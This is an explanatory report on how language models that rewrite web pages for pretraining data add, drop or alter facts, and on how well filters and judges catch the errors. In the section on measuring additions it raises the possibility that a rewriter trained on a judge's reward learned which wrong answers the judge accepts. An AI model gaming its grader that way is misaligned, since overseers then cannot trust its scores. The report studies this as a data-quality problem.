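# Factual errors in training documents rewritten by language models, and whether filters can catch them

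## Why do developers have models rewrite training documents, and what counts as an error?

In synthetic rephrasing, one language model rewrites existing documents, usually web pages, so that developers can train another model on the results. Developers use the rewritten documents for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge corpus. The largest training runs now use tens of trillions of tokens. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so a model scores as well for correctly predicting a false sentence as a true one, and it learns errors in the corpus as readily as facts.

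The source document is the original text, and the rewriter is the model that rewrites it. The rewrite can be a paraphrase, a summary, a set of questions and answers, or an expanded version of the source document.

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Raw pages make poor training material. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a typical cleaning process, in which software extracts the text from each page's code, strips out menus and footers, removes exact and near duplicates, and discards spam. Classifiers then sort the rest by language, topic and educational value. Developers commonly add a quality score that rates how useful or well written a document looks. One such classifier was built for the open corpus FineWeb and rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining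 Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) treats a 4 or 5 as high quality and a 0 or 1 as low.

Filtering improves the quality of training text but leaves developers with less of it. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the field moved from books and Wikipedia to hundreds of gigabytes of web text, and then to trillion-token corpora that cover most of the crawlable web. After that the supply levelled off. Repeating the good pages has limited benefit. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that four or more passes over the same text bring diminishing returns or overfitting, in which a model memorises its data and generalises worse.

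Developers rewrite training documents to get more out of pages they already hold, including pages they would otherwise discard. The team behind ELMOD, a small German-first model, took 83.93 billion tokens of German web text that a classifier had marked as educationally weak and had a rewriter turn them into 73.33 billion tokens of textbook passages and blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten text performed about as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored higher (*From Data to Device*, 2026). The benefit seems to depend on how bad the pages were. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) mixed original and rewritten text half and half. Average benchmark scores rose by 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points for two ordinary English web corpora and by more than 3 for German, Spanish and Italian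 web text, but did not rise for a corpus already filtered for educational value. Results like these encourage developers to rewrite messier pages, where the rewriter has to guess the most.

### WRAP and its premise

Maini and colleagues started the current practice with WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). They split C4, an English web corpus of about 170 billion tokens, into passages and had Mistral-7B, a fairly small and freely available model, rewrite them in four styles: language a toddler could follow, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and abstruse prose, and a conversation of questions and answers. The Wikipedia prompt is a single sentence requesting a paraphrase "in high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia", with no rule against adding or dropping facts. The team did cap each passage at 300 tokens, because they had noticed that longer ones often lost information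 when rewritten.

They then mixed rewrites and original pages in equal parts, so that the new model would still be trained on the typos and clutter of real web text. On C4, the mixture made pretraining about three times faster. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture averaged 49.4 percent on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4 percent for a model trained on the same original pages without the rewrites.

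In earlier synthetic corpora, such as the artificial textbooks behind Microsoft's Phi models, a large model wrote the text from scratch, so every fact came from its parametric knowledge (what it recalls from training rather than reads in a supplied document). WRAP was meant to take the information from a web page and only the style from the rewriter. The argument was that a small model would therefore be enough, because the method "does not rely on the LLM as a knowledge bank", and that the factual errors of large models would stay out of the corpus.

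Maini and colleagues used 1,000 samples to test whether rephrasing keeps a text's meaning. They turned each text into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how close each rewrite was to its original. Rewrites were closer to their originals than the two halves of a single document were to each other, and the team concluded that rephrasing keeps the meaning without adding information. This measure is coarse, however, because two passages that differ in one date can have almost the same vector.

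Their own results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions as answers, hint at the opposite. The model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0 percent, while the model trained on the corresponding original pages scored 34.1 percent. The researchers suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions while rephrasing. If so, Mistral-7B was using its parametric knowledge to change the content of pages, which the premise rules out.

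### How common rewriting has become

Within two years, rewriting grew from an experiment on 1.3-billion-parameter models to a standard part of preparing training data. Pieler and colleagues produced 1.6 trillion rewritten tokens in four languages while replicating WRAP. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains open models, rephrased about 2 trillion tokens for its web corpus Nemotron-CC, according to Niklaus and colleagues. Their own open dataset, FinePhrase, adds another 486 billion. NVIDIA at first rephrased only pages in its top quality tier. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used five prompts to rewrite pages in the next tier down, drawn from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, filtered and synthetic web pages together made up about 49 percent of the first training phase and 38 percent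 of the second.

The largest documented effort was for the Trinity models of the American company Arcee AI. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company Datology AI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for them, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web pages. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Closed laboratories disclose much less. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* links OpenAI's GPT-5 to the trend toward synthetic training data, but Datology sells such data and has an interest in the trend being real.

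Developers also train on documents that other companies have rewritten. NVIDIA, for example, publishes most of its data. The training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes 10.9 percent of its tokens from NVIDIA's high-quality synthetic subset, which the developers included twice, and another 3.0 percent from an NVIDIA collection of questions and answers. Errors from one company's rewriter can therefore enter models whose developers never rewrote those pages themselves.

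Not all developers rewrite training documents. Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens with no model-generated text, and tried to remove AI-written pages from the data it collected. The model is competitive with others of its size, so rewriting is optional.

### How much freedom the rewriter has

"Rewriting" covers tasks that differ greatly in how much new content the model can add. The most restrictive allow only deletion. When Microsoft AI uses a language model to clean difficult web pages, the model may only keep or remove existing text, so it can drop facts but not write new ones.

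Prompts for paraphrasing vary in strictness. *KItCAT* (2026), a paper on training models to absorb new documents, reprints a strict one with the instruction not to "remove, alter, or add any factual information". The prompt also requires a text of about the same length that differs substantially from the original in vocabulary, sentence structure and style. This second requirement makes the first harder to meet, since every replaced word could change the claim. WRAP's one-sentence Wikipedia prompt also leaves the rewriter free to change the wording, but it doesn't prohibit changes to the facts.

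Other prompts ask the rewriter to condense, so it must decide what matters. One of the Nemotron-CC prompts forbids adding or altering details but also tells the rewriter to disregard content without useful facts or knowledge. ELMOD's rewrites were about an eighth shorter than their sources, and its developers think the missing text was "likely" repetitive, colloquial or non-educational.

Changing a page's format alters it more than rewording does. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) distinguishes rephrasing, which polishes a page's wording, from reformatting, which restructures its content, and rewards its rewriter for staying grounded in the source during both. Some formats make it hard to avoid adding content. A multiple-choice question needs wrong options, and a mathematical word problem, one of the formats that Niklaus and colleagues tested,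 needs quantities and a worked solution that an ordinary page may not contain.

In the most permissive rewriting, the developer wants new material. One Datology prompt has the model continue a page in the same style, and in ReWire, a 2025 method, the model plans and writes an improved version of a weak page. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a model develop web pages on mathematics into textbook sections with definitions and illustrative examples. NVIDIA departed further from the source in a set of 4.3 million scientific questions. A model wrote each question with a web passage as inspiration, then answered it in a second step without the passage. Every fact in such an answer comes from the model's parametric knowledge, so there is no source to check the answer against.

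All these prompts record what developers asked for. A rewriter under strict orders can still get a date wrong.

### Addition, contradiction and omission

A rewrite can depart from its source in three ways. An invented source sentence can illustrate them: "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost about £4 million."

- An addition is a statement that the source does not support. "Built by a Glasgow firm, the bridge opened in 1932 and cost about £4 million" adds a builder.
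- A contradiction is a statement that the source denies. "The bridge opened in 1923 and cost about £4 million" has the year wrong.
- An omission is a statement of the source that the rewrite lacks. "The bridge opened in 1932" leaves out the cost.

Real rewrites mix omissions and additions. "The bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work" leaves out the bridge's cost and adds a construction period that isn't in the source. Changing one small word can also do both. A rewriter that turns "about £4 million" into "exactly £4 million" drops the qualification and adds precision the source doesn't support.

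A rewrite is faithful if its source supports all of its statements. By that definition, a rewrite consisting only of "The bridge opened in 1932" is faithful if the source gives that date, however much else it leaves out. A fidelity check compares a rewrite with its source document and keeps or discards the rewrite. A check that looks in the source for support for each statement in the rewrite can catch additions and contradictions, but not missing facts. To catch those, it has to look in the rewrite for the facts in the source. It also has to decide which losses matter, because developers want the rewriter to drop advertisements and menus.

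Hallucination here means an addition or contradiction that the rewriter presents as fact. An invented statement that the bridge charged a £2 toll until 1950 would be a hallucination, but a £2 toll invented for a word problem would not, because it is openly part of an exercise. One hallucination does little harm among trillions of tokens. The larger worry is factual drift, in which many small departures or repeated rewriting gradually change the claims in a corpus. Some documents are already rewritten more than once. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a model translate web pages from nine languages into English and then applied four of its rephrasing prompts to the best translations, so the facts in those documents passed through a model twice.

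### Faithful is not the same as true

A statement is true if it agrees with the world, whatever the source document says. Researchers have not always distinguished truth from faithfulness, which is agreement with the source. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers measure factual correctness against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness, while others measure it against knowledge of the world, as the survey itself does. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that researchers still used several overlapping sets of terms.

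*HalluLens* (2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with a model's input or its training data. If a rewriter invents the Glasgow builder and a second model learns the invention from its training data and repeats it, the second model's statement is wrong. Under this definition it isn't a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases. Assume that the bridge really did open in 1932.

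| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The source has 1932, and so does the rewrite. | The source has a misprint, 1923, and the rewrite copies it. |
| Unfaithful | The source has the misprint 1923, and the rewriter corrects it to 1932. | The source has 1932, and the rewrite has 1935. |

In the taxonomy's example of unfaithfulness, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary says the regulator rejected it, which is both unfaithful and false. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A rewrite that calls water odourless is unfaithful but true, as are any corrections Mistral-7B made to misconceptions in the WRAP corpus. A rewrite can also be unfaithful but true when the model adds a correct fact from its parametric knowledge, such as the name of the bridge's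 designer. The worst faithful but false rewrite may be a Wikipedia-style paraphrase of a health myth, because it keeps the claim and removes the clumsy prose that might have warned a reader or lowered the page's quality score.

A fidelity check compares the rewrite with its source, so it distinguishes the rows of the table but not the columns. It passes the copied misprint and rejects the correction. A truth check tests statements against outside evidence or a model's own knowledge, so it distinguishes the columns instead. It passes the correction, along with any true statement the rewriter added. However, the evidence or knowledge it needs may be missing. A judge model, which is a language model used to grade another model's text, may have learned a lot about Ebola vaccines but nothing about a provincial bridge, whereas a fidelity check needs only the source page to quickly confirm whether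 the rewrite copied the year correctly.

Quality scores are meant to measure a document's usefulness. They don't distinguish factual errors, and they are usually assigned without checking the source. They can also misjudge usefulness. After training of Nemotron 3 Nano had begun, NVIDIA found that its classifiers had given high scores to translated advertisements and everyday conversations. It then used a language model to filter the translated collection again, removing about a tenth of it before release.

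## How do false statements get into a rewritten document?

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ReWire, a method from Meta and two American universities. ReWire gives its rewriter unusual freedom, which makes it easy to see where errors come from. It starts with Common Crawl pages that have passed simple rules on things like length and repetition. Developers would normally use a classifier to pick the best tenth of these pages and discard the rest. ReWire rewrites all of them first, then picks the best rewrites.

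### One page's route through ReWire

One of the pages Nguyen and colleagues reprint is about surgery without blood transfusions. Software seems to have replaced many of its words with near-synonyms. Bloodless surgery appears as a "cost-effective different" and a transfusion as a "blood transplant", and Serbian phrases advertising heart examinations interrupt three of the sentences. The page contains four claims: bloodless surgery saves money, it reduces or removes the need for transfusions, more patients will be able to have it as methods improve, and it is hard to use in emergencies.

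The developers put the page into a prompt for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The prompt describes the page as an AI assistant's draft for some task. Llama must work out what the task was, "pretend to be the expert who is most skillful" at it, and write a plan before starting the new version. One of the suggested planning questions starts from the premise that the current solution is totally wrong. This framing encourages Llama to fix the page's claims, which a request to paraphrase would not.

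Llama then writes the improved version. The prompt tells it to use information from the draft where useful, remove "any noise or digression", and supply "more coherent and in-depth reasoning". The result should not be shorter than the original, and the prompt does not forbid adding new facts.

The rewritten surgery page is fluent and about twice as long as the original. The advertising is gone, and "blood transplant" is now "blood transfusion". But the original discusses cost and mentions no medical benefit, while the rewrite adds two. One is that bloodless surgery "decreases the risk of transfusion-related complications", and the other, in the conclusion, is that it improves patient safety and outcomes. The first is nearly self-evident, since a patient who gets no transfusion can't suffer complications from one, but the second needs evidence, and the rewrite contains none.

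The last step is a quality filter. Nguyen and colleagues trained a fastText classifier, a small, fast program that scores a text by its words and short word sequences. Half of its 400,000 training documents were examples of good text: AI-generated answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random ReWire outputs. The developers keep the 10 percent of rewrites with the highest scores. The classifier receives only the rewrite and measures how much it resembles a helpful explanation. An invented benefit of surgery doesn't lower the score, and may raise it if it makes the text more like an explanation.

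The scores also depend very little on the quality of the original page. Across 10,000 documents, the rank correlation between a page's score and its rewrite's score was only 0.179, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. About 82 percent of the rewrites that passed the filter came from pages that normal filtering would have discarded. Nguyen and colleagues read this as evidence that ReWire can turn poor pages into good text. That seems right for style, but it is less reassuring for facts, because a nearly empty page can produce a rewrite with a high score.

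Another of their examples is close to that limit. The page is random words scattered around search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a clear guide to three ways of putting a spreadsheet into Microsoft's note-taking program, including the menus and buttons to click. All of those instructions came from what the model had learned in its own training. Nguyen and colleagues write that their method lets the model "fill in the gaps", concede that this risks adding hallucinations to the training set, and suggest that future work could add filters for truthfulness.

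### What the prompts permit

Few rewriting prompts go as far as ReWire's, but the others also differ from one another. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used five prompts with a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral to rewrite text for NVIDIA's web corpus. *REPRO* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) used a much stricter prompt for RePro, a 4-billion-parameter rewriter trained to stay close to its source.

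| Prompt | Adding facts | Removing content |
|---|---|---|
| WRAP, Wikipedia style | No rule | No rule |
| Nemotron-CC, Wikipedia style | No rule (WRAP's prompt) | No rule |
| Nemotron-CC, Distill | Forbidden | Condense, but keep key facts, examples and reasoning |
| Nemotron-CC, Extract Knowledge | Forbidden, as is altering details | Leave out whatever has no useful facts |
| Nemotron-CC, Knowledge List | Each point needs support in the text | Keep only key information |
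| Nemotron-CC, Diverse QA | No rule, but answers must be "correct" | Ask up to eight questions |
| ReWire | No rule, and a request for deeper reasoning | Remove noise, but make the text no shorter |
| RePro | Forbidden, as are assumptions | Delete only clearly irrelevant content |

Only one of Nemotron-CC's five prompts contains its strictest instruction, "Only restate what is already in the text". By Su and colleagues' token counts, the three prompts that restrict the model to its source produced about 35 percent of the synthetic text, and WRAP's prompt, which has no such restriction, produced about 38 percent.

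Su and colleagues used only the permissive prompt on their lowest-quality pages. They had noticed that these pages contained more noise and errors, and chose the Wikipedia style to clean them up. The model therefore has the fewest restrictions on the pages where it has to guess the most.

The word "correct" in the question-and-answer prompt is ambiguous. If a page gives the wrong year for a treaty, the "correct" answer could be either the year on the page or the actual year, and the prompt doesn't specify which. WRAP's prompts have a different weakness. Each begins by describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", so the model is told to be detailed whether or not the passage contains any detail.

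RePro's prompt forbids any claim not found in the original and lists what the model may delete, such as menus, unrelated links and privacy notices. When a sentence mixes relevant and irrelevant material, the model should cut only the irrelevant part. Despite the rule against new claims, RePro's output added one to a list of five facts about Gallipoli.

### Filling gaps and padding thin pages

A rewriter will fill gaps even when the developer wants only a paraphrase. Maini and colleagues printed several of WRAP's rewrites alongside their sources, and the additions are easy to find. One source is a turkey burger recipe that breaks off as the cook adds spices to the meat. Mistral-7B finished the recipe, with the burgers cooking for "about 5 minutes on each side" in a skillet and then for another 2 to 3 minutes under the broiler. The source gives no cooking times, and a bad guess for minced poultry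 could make somebody ill.

When Mistral rewrote a page about the 2015 Chrysler 200, it filled gaps in two broken sentences, producing one claim that is probably true and another that is almost certainly false. The page said the car "is rated 8.4 by The", which Mistral completed as "The Car Connection", a car review website. The page also contained the fragment "We have 4,850,420", which Mistral turned into 4,850,420 listings for one version of the car. Millions of listings for a single version are hard to believe, and elsewhere on the page a car site advertises 1,258 Chrysler 200s nearby. The rewrite states both completions with the same confidence.

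Pages with little content make the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues compared 1,000 pages with their ReWire versions, using the same vector measure as the WRAP team. When a page and its rewrite had very low similarity, the original was often short and uninformative, or a jumble of loosely related items such as product listings. In those cases, Llama invented more and paraphrased less. ReWire's length rule probably adds to this. The model has to delete noise and still return at least as much text, so it must replace any advertisements it removes with other text.

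Padding can be harmless. A WRAP rewrite of a short list of facts opens with the claim that the facts "have garnered significant attention", which is empty and unsupported but unlikely to mislead anyone about the subject. But when the model pads a page about surgery in the same way, the sentences it adds are medical claims.

### Small changes of wording

Compression also introduces less obvious errors. Qualifiers such as "can", "about" or "in some patients" are easy to drop because they take up space and add little to a sentence's rhythm. On the Chrysler page, the car "can fetch a premium" for its style and horsepower. Mistral's version changed this to "Despite the premium price", which turns a possibility into a fact. A fashion page about what people are wearing "this year" became a page about a shift "in recent years".

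Synonyms can also introduce errors, even when the rewrite is no shorter than the original. In another WRAP sample, a promise to save all answers to a survey on stress at work "anonymously" became a promise that they would be "kept confidential". Researchers running an anonymous survey don't know who gave which answer, while those running a confidential one may know and promise not to tell. Many readers would miss the difference, but it would matter to a respondent deciding whether to criticise an employer. The prompt was for a "diverse" paraphrase, which encourages the model to replace words even when the original wording is exact.

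Su and colleagues found that their model tended to produce "over-simplified outputs with reduced detail" as they gave it more text at once. WRAP limited its inputs to 300 tokens to address the same problem. Neither team counted how often a lost detail was a qualifier whose loss changed the meaning. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their rewrites were accurate or faithful to the original pages.

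### Cutting long documents into pieces

Developers split documents to reduce this loss of detail. Su and colleagues limited each piece, including the prompt, to 512 tokens for the Wikipedia-style prompt, 1,000 for questions and answers and for lists, 1,400 for Extract Knowledge and 2,000 for Distill. They discarded any single line that exceeded the limit. Yu and Xiong split documents into pieces of about 2,000 tokens, had the model rewrite each piece independently, and joined the results.

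A model that rewrites a page in pieces has less context when the pieces are shorter. Suppose the first piece of a page about a bridge gives its name and opening date, and the second starts with "It closed for repairs two years later." The second piece doesn't show what closed, or when. When the model turns it into encyclopaedia prose, it can keep the sentence vague, which makes poor training text, or guess the missing details. Losing a heading such as "Common myths" or "Arguments of the critics" is even more serious, because the text below it then looks like plain statements of fact.

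The turkey burger recipe may be an example. The passage stops partway through the instructions, probably because of WRAP's 300-token limit, so the real cooking times may well have been in the page's next passage. If so, the rewriter made up cooking times even though the original page gave the real ones.

Splitting a document into small pieces preserves details that the model would drop from large ones, but it also removes context, which the model then has to infer.

 

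The limits that these teams chose, from 300 to about 2,000 tokens, suggest that developers have not settled the matter.

### Turning prose into questions and answers

A language model that rewrites a page as questions and answers has to make up the questions, and the page doesn't always contain the answers. The original stress survey page had a link to the questionnaire in several languages. In Mistral's version, a reader asks for the link and the answer is "Yes, here is the link", with no link after it. A model trained on many such exchanges may learn to offer things it can't provide.

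The question can also contain the error. For the turkey burger page, Mistral wrote "What makes these frozen burgers so good?" and answered that the seasonings are strong and spicy. The passage supports the answer, but the burgers in the recipe are made fresh. The writer mentions frozen ones only to say there is nothing wrong with them. Anyone who checked only the answers would miss this error.

Nemotron-CC's version of the format is more demanding, because the prompt suggests yes-or-no questions, comparisons, multiple-choice questions and problems that test mathematical, physical or logical reasoning. A passage about the history of a factory may offer nothing to calculate, so a model that follows the suggestion has to add material of its own. This prompt produced almost 500 billion tokens from the high-quality pages, more than any of the other four prompts. Su and colleagues attached the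 questions and answers to the end of the original passage. This is a safeguard, though perhaps an unintended one, because a model that trains on a wrong answer usually sees the right information just above it.

### Correcting the source

A rewriter can also change a statement because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. WRAP's results on TruthfulQA suggested this, and *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly. The paper uses the term "harmful factuality hallucination" for cases where the model replaces a false statement in its source with a true one, without being asked to and without telling the reader.

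Researchers replaced the names of people, places and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones. For "soft" replacements, they represented each name as a vector *v*, added random noise *δ* scaled by a strength *α*, and chose the word in a model's vocabulary whose vector was closest to *v* + *αδ*. At the usual strength of 0.1, "Einstein" might become "Bohr". For "hard" replacements, they had GPT-4o choose a different name of the same type and similar length.

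Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the texts, rephrased them, and answered questions about them. The rephrasing prompt resembles one a developer of training data might write: "Rephrase the given text while preserving its meaning." Li and colleagues counted an error as corrected when the original name appeared in the output and the planted one did not. The table gives corrections as a percentage of planted errors.

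| Model | Rephrasing, soft | Rephrasing, hard | Summary, soft | Summary, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 5.0 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3B | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 1B | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These percentages understate how often a model corrects an error it doesn't leave out. When GPT-4o rephrased texts with soft replacements, neither name appeared in the output in 46 percent of cases. It restored the original name in about a fifth of the remaining cases. Prominent names were the most likely to change. In GPT-4o's summaries, the rate rose to 20.5 percent for soft replacements of names central to the text.

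Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more because they have more knowledge. The Llama results and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit this conclusion. But o4-mini had the highest correction rate on summaries and o1 had the lowest on rephrasing, so size is at best part of the explanation. Rewriters for pretraining data are often small, so the rates for the smaller Llama models are more relevant to much of the existing data.

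The models corrected hard replacements much less often than soft ones. A soft replacement fits a whole name into a single vocabulary word, so some of the results probably look like typing errors, which any competent rewriter would fix. Hard replacements are closer to the mistakes a person might make. The texts came from Wikipedia, which language models know well, so corrections would presumably be rarer on a page about a less familiar subject, such as a village fair.

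When Li and colleagues told the models to use only the knowledge in the given text, the rate of soft replacements in summaries fell by about half for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a rewriting prompt matters, and that wording alone doesn't solve the problem.

This behaviour isn't obviously harmful to a training corpus. Every correction in the experiment made the text truer, because Li and colleagues had planted only falsehoods. The worry is that a rewriter might also change a true statement because it contradicts what the model learned. For example, if a page reports that a country has a new prime minister, a rewriter whose training ended before the election might replace the name with the previous prime minister's. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens.

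### Six versions of a page about Gallipoli

Yu and Xiong reprint a short web page with six rewrites of it, so readers can compare the methods claim by claim. The page is a list called "5 Facts About Gallipoli", surrounded by advertising and leftover technical text. According to the list, Gallipoli is a peninsula in Turkey that British and colonial forces attacked in 1915, during the First World War, in what became known as the Dardanelles Campaign. The list gives the deaths by country: 43,000 for Britain, 15,000 for France, 8,700 for Australia, 2,700 for New Zealand and 1,370 for India. It also says that the Allies withdrew and that people mark the campaign on ANZAC Day.

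Four of the rewrites come from versions of RePro, Yu and Xiong's rewriter. The standard version was trained with rewards for quality and for faithfulness to the source. A second version was first trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites, a third had no faithfulness rewards, and a fourth used a fastText classifier to measure quality.

| Version | The death figures | Start of the attack | The withdrawal |
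|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | Deaths | 1915 | No reason given |
| RePro | "Casualties" | 1915 | "Despite initial advances" |
| RePro after imitating GPT-4o | Killed | 1915 | Because of heavy casualties and "strategic challenges" |
| RePro without faithfulness rewards | Killed, as "estimates ranging from" the five figures | 19 May 1915 | January 1916, after failing to reach its objectives |
| RePro with fastText reward | No figures | No date | No reason given |
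| WRAP | Deaths | 1915 | No reason given |
| ReWire | Deaths | 19 February 1915 | January 1916, after a "disastrous defeat" |

All the versions except the fastText one copy the five numbers correctly, but two change what the numbers mean. RePro calls them "casualties", a military term that normally includes the wounded, so the losses look much smaller than they were. The version without faithfulness rewards presents the five national totals as a range of estimates.

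The original gives only a year for the attack, but two rewriters added different exact dates. ReWire gives 19 February, the day Allied warships began bombarding the Ottoman defences. The other version gives 19 May as the start of the operation, more than three weeks after the troops landed on 25 April. A reader without another source would have no reason to prefer either date.

The withdrawal is the most instructive claim because the additions are so small. Yu and Xiong write that RePro "strictly adheres to the original content and structure", and compared with ReWire it does. Yet it adds initial advances that the page doesn't mention, and historians could dispute whether a few narrow beachheads count as an advance. The version that first imitated GPT-4o adds a cause for the withdrawal, which is broadly right but also not on the page. Both additions seem to come from turning a list into flowing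 prose. A list can put two facts side by side without relating them, but prose needs connections, and words such as "despite" and "due to" assert a contrast or a cause. The model broke the rule against new claims while following the prompt's instruction to write well.

ReWire added by far the most, including the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the geography of the straits, three named battles and Winston Churchill's resignation. Most of this is true, and a student would learn more from it than from the original list, but some of it is false. In the rewrite, Mustafa Kemal leads the Ottoman forces, but he commanded a division, and the German general Otto Liman von Sanders commanded the army. The rewrite also calls the campaign a "significant turning point" in the war, which is questionable because the attack failed and left the front much as it had been. WRAP made milder additions,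 correctly expanding the abbreviation ANZAC and calling the campaign "a symbol of bravery and sacrifice".

The fastText version mostly removes facts instead of adding them. It describes the page instead of restating it, with sentences about how "the text outlines five significant facts", and omits the year, the name of the campaign and every death figure. It also adds a "substantial loss of life on both sides", although the page lists only Allied deaths. Yu and Xiong found that this rewriter had learned to write in an academic tone because the classifier rewarded it. The classifier gave high scores to text that had lost nearly all its facts, and the same kind of classifier is used to select which ReWire documents enter the training data.

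## How often do rewrites depart from their sources?

The six Gallipoli rewrites show how much one page can change. To measure how often rewrites depart from their sources, researchers have a model rewrite a sample of documents, then use software, usually a judge model, to count the departures. The resulting error rates range from under 4 percent to 65 percent, partly because the rewriters differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

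### Recall and precision

Suppose a source document contains 20 facts. A rewrite keeps 19 of them and adds six new statements, for a total of 25. There are two obvious ways to score the rewrite.

- Recall is the share of the source's facts that the rewrite keeps: 19 / 20 = 95 percent.
- Precision is the share of the rewrite's statements that the source supports: 19 / 25 = 76 percent.

Omissions lower recall, additions lower precision, and contradictions lower both. If the rewriter had got the twentieth fact wrong instead of leaving it out, recall would still be 95 percent, but precision would fall to 19 / 26, or 73 percent.

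Neither number measures how much of the rewrite is true. Suppose everything in the source is true, and so are five of the six additions. Then 24 of the 25 statements (96 percent) are true, but a judge that fails any document containing a factual error would fail the rewrite. The same text can therefore score 95, 76 or 96 percent, or fail outright, depending on the measure.

ReWire's version of the Gallipoli page kept every fact on the original list, so its recall is perfect, but it also added more than a dozen new statements.

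### Facts that go missing

Yu and Xiong used recall to compare their rewriter, RePro, with WRAP and ReWire on 30,000 randomly chosen web documents. To measure recall, they listed the key points in each original and checked whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted each one. They borrowed the measure from research on models that write long answers from retrieved documents.

RePro's rewrites supported 95 percent of the key points, so they omitted at most 5 percent. RePro omitted up to 92 percent fewer key points than the other two methods, so the worse of those two omitted at most a little over 60 percent.

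Some of those losses may be harmless or even intended. ReWire prompts the model to remove digressions, and a key point on a messy web page could be part of an advertisement. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a prompt alone doesn't stop a model from dropping content. WRAP prompts only for a paraphrase, and Yu and Xiong found that their own base model, prompted without further training, tended to produce shorter, summary-like text.

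At 95 percent, a page with 20 key points would have one lost or contradicted, on average. High recall alone is also weak evidence of a good rewriter, because a rewriter can get perfect recall by copying the page. Yu and Xiong expected a version of RePro trained only for faithfulness to learn to do this, so they didn't test one.

A bigger limitation is that recall doesn't measure additions, such as the "initial advances" that RePro added to a passage on Gallipoli. Because ReWire's prompt encourages the model to add material, recall probably misses most of the errors in its rewrites.

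### Answers that the source doesn't support

The best measurement of additions and contradictions is for documents rewritten as questions and answers. It comes from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, in which the same two researchers describe a second system, SynPro. They used OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to turn each of 1,000 web documents into as many as eight question-answer pairs. They had not used these documents to train the rewriter. A judge model then compared each pair with its source and labelled it as faithful, as having a wrong or unsupported answer, or as asking about something the source doesn't cover.

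Without special training, the rewriter was faithful 34.8 percent of the time. It gave wrong or unsupported answers 57.0 percent of the time, and the remaining 8 percent or so were questions about something else. Training with rewards that included one for faithfulness raised the faithful share to 96.1 percent. A version trained without that reward reached 55.0 percent, so some of the improvement came from the model getting better at the task in general.

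If each of a document's eight pairs had a 96.1 percent chance of being faithful, and errors were independent, about 27 percent of documents would contain at least one unfaithful pair. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would lower that share, but the error rate per document would still be higher than the rate per answer.

The judge that produced the 96.1 percent figure also supplied the faithfulness reward during training, so the score could have risen because the rewriter's answers improved or because it learned which bad answers the judge accepts. The judge's verdicts differed from its reference labels about 5 percent of the time, which is more than the 3.9 percent of errors it found in the trained rewriter's output. The untrained rewriter's 34.8 percent is more trustworthy because that model was not trained on the judge's reward.

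The judge's instructions require an answer to be "correct and supported by the original text". This wording, like the word "correct" in Nemotron-CC's prompt, leaves unclear how to treat an answer that copies an error from the page.

As an independent check, the researchers used a program to extract names, such as those of people and places, from each set of questions and answers, then looked for those names in the source. More than 80 percent of the names matched in 76 percent of the trained rewriter's samples, compared with 62 percent of the untrained model's. The paper calls this measure recall, but it is closer to precision because the names come from the rewrite.

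That is a gain of 14 percentage points, while the judge's figures show a gain of 61. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can get an answer wrong without introducing a new name, and some new names are harmless, as when it writes "United States" where the page has "US". Still, the independent check supports only the much more modest claim that training made the rewriter invent fewer names.

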